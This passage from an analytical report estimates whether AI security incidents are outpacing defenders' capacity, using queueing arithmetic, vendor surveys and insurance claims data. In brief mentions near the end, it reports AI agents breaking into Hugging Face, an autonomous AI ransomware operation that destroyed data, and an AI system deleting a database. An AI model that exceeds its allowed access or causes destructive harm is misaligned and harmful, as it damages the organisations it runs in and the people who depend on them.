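t = ln(120 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(1.55 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 0.61 years

Workload therefore overtakes capacity after about seven months, when both are at roughly 131 incidents a month.

Delays grow well before then. Incidents don't arrive evenly, so a busy week leaves a queue, and the team needs spare capacity to clear it. For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from an incident's arrival to its resolution is:

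average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

At the start this is 1 ÷ (120 − 100) = 0.05 months, or about a day and a half. The backlog column includes only the incidents that accumulate once arrivals exceed capacity.

| Month | Arrivals per month | Capacity per month | Average time to resolve | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 1.5 days | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 123 | 2.0 days | 0 |
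| 4 | 116 | 126 | 3.0 days | 0 |
| 6 | 124 | 129 | 7.3 days | 0 |
| 12 | 155 | 138 | Formula no longer applies | 38 |
| 18 | 193 | 148 | Formula no longer applies | 220 |
| 24 | 240 | 159 | Formula no longer applies | 595 |

By month 4 the average time has doubled, but a manager who looked only at the monthly totals would see no problem, because the team can still handle ten more incidents a month than it receives. By month 24 the backlog equals nearly four months of the team's work.

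A single round of hiring only delays the point at which workload exceeds capacity. If the company raised its starting capacity by 20%, from 120 to 144, workload would overtake it after about 15 months instead of seven. Slowing workload growth from 55% to 30% a year, for instance by restricting what agents can do, would delay that point to about 18 months with no extra staff at the start. Workload will eventually exceed capacity unless capacity grows at least as fast.

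### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that incidents arrive randomly and independently, that most take little time and a few take much longer, and that the whole team works on one incident at a time in order of arrival. None of these assumptions holds for real teams. For example, a flaw in a widely used product can cause dozens of incidents on the same day, which makes the queue longer than the formula predicts.

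Dividing the work among analysts also lengthens the average time. Twelve analysts who each resolve ten incidents a month can together resolve 120, but each incident takes about three days even when no others are waiting, twice the formula's result. Teams usually deal with urgent incidents first, so serious ones wait less than the average and minor ones wait longer.

Finally, the formula assumes that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle, but just before the crossing they don't. For month 7 it gives an average delay of 29 days and about 121 open incidents, up from 30 in month 6. A team still resolving incidents as fast as they arrived would not accumulate 90 more in a month. Real delays would therefore rise more gradually around the crossing, but still begin to rise months before it.

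### A real backlog

The US National Vulnerability Database illustrates this comparison, although it covers software flaws in general. In 2025, NIST's analysts processed about 6,000 fewer records than CVE.ICU counted as newly published. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

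NIST responded partly by reducing its workload. It now processes only the most important flaws, and it no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. It reanalyses an altered record only if it knows that the change matters. A company could similarly shrink its backlog of AI incidents by closing minor alerts without investigating them. That may be sensible, but it wouldn't mean that the company had greater capacity to investigate incidents.

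### The data an organisation would need

To make this comparison, an organisation needs monthly counts of the incidents that required a response, those it resolved and those still open, all using a definition that doesn't change. It also needs to know when each incident began, when staff noticed it, when they resolved it and how many hours they spent on it.

Capacity is harder to measure than workload. A team that receives 100 incidents and resolves 100 might be able to handle 105 or 200, so the number resolved measures its capacity only when there is a backlog. Otherwise, the organisation can estimate capacity by dividing the hours available by the hours each incident takes. Five analysts who each have 120 hours a month for incident work have 600 hours in total, enough for 120 incidents that take five hours each.

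Recording how staff discovered each incident helps to show whether a rise in incidents comes from better detection. It also helps to record how many tasks agents complete, because wider use can increase the number of incidents even when the rate per task stays the same.

Incident counts also don't measure severity. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that harm, such as financial loss or disruption, should be the main outcome in cybersecurity statistics. An organisation could therefore compare losses as well as incidents. If the average loss doubles, its protection has not kept pace, even if its team resolves every incident on time.

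### Four comparisons between organisations

No public dataset contains these figures for AI security incidents. Some surveys instead compare organisations with stronger and weaker defences. Kroll grouped firms by overall cyber maturity, and Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) groups them by how much access they give their AI systems. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) compares firms that have many AI security controls with firms that have few. Fastly's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026) compares other firms with those that call themselves "AI-first", meaning they built AI into their core processes from the outset.

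| Survey | Outcome | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll | AI-related incident in two years | 89% (very low maturity) | 54% (very high maturity) | 1,000 |
| Teleport | Confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 76% (AI has excess access) | 17% (least privilege) | 205 |
| BCG | Significant impact, for each of three AI threats | 30% to 46% (up to three controls) | 18% to 29% (seven or more controls) | 44 in the two groups |
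| Fastly | Average recovery time from security incidents | 6.8 months (AI-first) | 3.9 months (others) | 2,000 |

All four sponsors sell products or services that these results help to promote. Still, the results all agree, and it would be surprising if limiting an agent's access had no effect. It is hard to work out how much of each gap the controls caused.

### Why such comparisons mislead

Research on ordinary cybersecurity shows that a simple comparison of incidents and defences can be badly misleading. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a mandatory official Israeli survey, which 2,020 of 2,500 firms completed. In the raw data, firms with more security measures were more likely to have had an incident. Attractive targets tend to buy more protection, and many firms buy it only after an attack.

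Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) observed the second effect directly in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. The two groups had similar protection in 2018. By 2022 the attacked organisations had products in an average of 1.91 of four core security categories, up from 1.31, while the others had barely changed, at 1.37. A survey of these firms in 2022 would therefore have shown better protection among the victims.

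Gandal and colleagues dealt with the problem by finding a reason why some firms had more controls *before* the incidents in the survey. The Israeli government had published security directives in June 2017. Of the firms surveyed, 993 knew about the directives, and 384 of those had implemented them fully. The researchers used only the differences in controls associated with full implementation, and accounted for characteristics that attract attackers, such as firm size and use of cloud services.

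The relationship then reversed. For the riskiest firms, having all six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This is much better evidence than a raw comparison, but a firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in other ways too, so part of the effect may come from general vigilance. The large estimate also rests on a small difference, since the firms that fully implemented the directives had only about one more control on average (15.8 out of 20, against 14.7).

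Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, describe the same reversal across other studies. Simple statistics can make security spending, or even installing updates, appear to increase the risk of compromise. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, good security is associated with fewer compromises.

Bias can also make controls look *more* effective than they are. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cites a finding that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the difference probably arises because well-run organisations have both multi-factor authentication and good recovery plans. The review also notes that vendors are unlikely to publish studies that find their own products ineffective.

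### Kroll and maturity

Kroll's gap of 35 percentage points is too large to dismiss as chance if both groups are reasonably large. Kroll puts only 10% of organisations in the "very high" category, so the 54% figure is probably based on about 100 firms, with a margin of error of about ten points.

Mature firms should notice more of their incidents, which would raise their figure and narrow the gap, so the real gap could be larger. But a firm that has just had an incident may think less of its own security, and if respondents' judgements fed into the maturity ratings, the incident itself would have helped to put the firm in the less mature group.

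Maturity also combines many factors. Kroll found that 69% of the most mature firms had a central AI platform strategy with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. The difference in incidents could come from this strategy and its controls, from better staff, or from more cautious use of AI. More than half of the most mature firms still had an incident within two years, so even a large effect would leave security teams with substantial work.

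Kroll's figures on losses are harder to interpret. More mature organisations suffered 50% less financial impact per dollar of revenue. If those organisations are also larger, they would tend to do better on this measure regardless of their security, because the cost of an incident rarely rises in proportion to revenue.

### Teleport and excess access

The most striking gap, between incident rates of 76% and 17%, comes from a survey by Teleport, which sells access controls for infrastructure. In December 2025, interviewers telephoned 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with at least 500 employees. A confirmed AI-related incident was reported by 35%, and another 24% suspected one, for a total of 59%. The two groups' rates average out to that total only if they include suspected incidents and about 71% of the organisations were in the group with the higher rate.

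That 71% is close to the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. The "least privilege" group therefore seems to be the roughly 60 firms that did not say this. But an AI system with the same access as an employee may still have far more than its task requires, so the group could include many firms that don't practise least privilege.

With a group of about 60, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to 28%, far below 76%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But firms that use AI most heavily may also give it the most access, and they would have more incidents whatever access they gave it. Teleport's results suggest such an effect: 72% of the firms that were confident in their AI deployment had confirmed or suspected incidents, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence presumably doesn't cause incidents, but firms that have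 deployed more AI may be more confident in it.

Heavier AI use probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If heavy users had an 85% chance of an incident and light users a 10% chance, whatever access they gave their AI, Teleport's figures would require 88% of the firms with excess access to be heavy users, but only 9% of the rest. Such a sharp division is unlikely, so access probably matters too, though by less than the factor of 4.5 that Teleport reports. Teleport calls access the best single predictor of incidents in the survey, but does not show a calculation that holds the amount of AI use constant.

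Two other biases could widen the gap. A respondent whose AI system has just deleted a database is more likely to conclude that the system had too much access. Firms with loose permissions and shared passwords may also be less able to work out what happened, which would leave them with more suspected incidents that they can neither confirm nor rule out.

Insurance data somewhat support the general idea. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, one analysis by the insurance broker Marsh linked tight management of powerful accounts to the second-largest reduction in claims among the controls it tested. Marsh didn't account for other differences between firms either, but it compared actual claims instead of suspicions.

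### BCG and the number of controls

BCG describes firms with more AI controls as "far less likely" to suffer significant impact from three threats: exploited AI vulnerabilities, data leaked to AI tools, and shadow AI. BCG surveyed 302 security leaders, but only 70 answered the question about controls. BCG compares the 18 firms with at least seven controls to the 26 with no more than three. It leaves out the 26 firms in between, whose answers could have shown whether harm falls steadily as firms add controls.

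The results for the 18 firms are 18%, 24% and 29%, which fit three, four and five firms out of 17. Even the widest possible gap, between 18% and 46%, would narrowly fail the usual statistical test. All three differences favour the firms with more controls, but they aren't independent evidence because the same respondents answered all three questions. BCG's result is compatible with the controls having a large benefit or almost none.

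### Fastly and recovery time

Fastly's survey covers all kinds of security incidents, so it tests whether heavy AI users recover more slowly from incidents in general. About three-quarters of the 2,000 respondents' firms counted as AI-first, formally or informally, so the label is too broad to identify unusually aggressive adopters.

Larger companies have more systems to restore and may be more likely to call themselves AI-first. Better detection could also lengthen recovery, since a firm that keeps finding compromised systems will take longer to declare the incident over. But Fastly also found that 51% of AI-first firms were confused about who handles incident response, compared with 23% of the others, and unclear responsibility could easily slow recovery. Fastly recommends protection for web applications, which it sells, but such a product wouldn't settle who is responsible for incident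 response.

Fastly's figures are not fully consistent. Fastly gives the difference between 6.8 and 3.9 months as 80 days, but it is about 88. It also puts the share of AI-first firms whose latest incident involved direct exploitation of AI at 44% in one passage and 34% in another.

The less publicised results for the whole sample are more useful here, because they cover both sides of the comparison in two successive years. The average number of incidents barely changed, from 40 per organisation in 2024 to 41 in 2025, while average recovery time fell from 7.34 months to 6.08. A general rule of queues, Little's law, converts these into a workload:

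average number of open incidents = arrivals per month × average time in the system

This gives about 24 open incidents per organisation in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Both numbers are probably too high, because respondents likely had a major incident in mind when they estimated recovery time. The fall still suggests that organisations were gaining ground against security incidents as a whole in 2025, even though most of these organisations were AI-first.

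### Is defence falling behind?

BCG (2025) surveyed 500 senior leaders and concluded that companies were adopting cyber defences too slowly to keep up with AI-driven attacks. Only 5% had significantly increased their security budget because of such attacks, and 69% had difficulty hiring people with skills in both AI and security. Measurements of ordinary security work fit this conclusion. Organisations fully repaired a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and NIST's backlog grew despite record output.

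This position does not easily explain why losses have not risen at the same pace. The cyber insurer Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, attacks on AI models or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). Its claims come from clients with average revenue of about $2 billion.

| Resilience's claims | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
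|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policies | 49.6 | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| Share of claims with a loss | 6.3% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Average loss on those claims | $846,000 | $784,000 | $470,000 |

Multiplying the three rows gives losses per 100 policies of about $2.6 million in the first half of 2024 and $0.7 million in the first half of 2026, a fall of 72%. Resilience attributes the recent rise in claims largely to lawsuits over data collection, which have little to do with attackers.

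Fraud is the exception, and AI may have contributed to its growth. Social engineering, in which attackers deceive people instead of breaking software, grew from 17.7% of losses to 85.3% over the two years. Because total losses fell so much, this implies that social engineering losses per policy rose by only about a third. The rest of the increase in share occurred because other losses mostly disappeared, especially those from large incidents at suppliers.

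AI incidents can occur without producing AI claims, since some go unrecognised and many cost too little for a claim. Recent claims can also become more expensive as lawsuits proceed. Resilience expects attacks by autonomous agents to cause losses eventually. Still, its figures are evidence that such attacks were not yet overwhelming large companies by mid-2026.

### Or does the record mainly show wider use and attention?

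The opposing view is that recorded incidents have increased because more people use AI and more journalists and researchers look for its failures. The insurance figures fit this view, as do estimates that AI use has grown faster than recorded incidents. So does the AI Index and McKinsey survey, in which the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%.

Attention alone poorly explains changes in what attackers can do. Resilience cites JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation in which an AI system did everything from reconnaissance to destroying data without a human operator, and corrected one failed step in 31 seconds. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which happened regardless of press coverage. News coverage probably also accounts for little of the rise in AI breaches among the organisations in IBM's breach study.

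Wider use is a better explanation than attention, but it doesn't show that defences are keeping up. Suppose the company with 100 incidents a month doubles its use of agents in a year, while each task becomes 30% less likely to cause an incident. The team then receives 140 incidents a month. If its monthly capacity has grown by 15%, from 120 incidents to 138, it starts to fall behind even though the agents have become safer.

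Several years of records from the same organisations could help distinguish between these explanations. If the growth comes from publicity, public reports should increase while the number of incidents in organisations' own logs stays flat. If it comes from wider use, logged incidents should increase roughly in proportion to the number of tasks agents complete. In either case, defence is falling behind only if unresolved incidents or losses from incidents are also growing.
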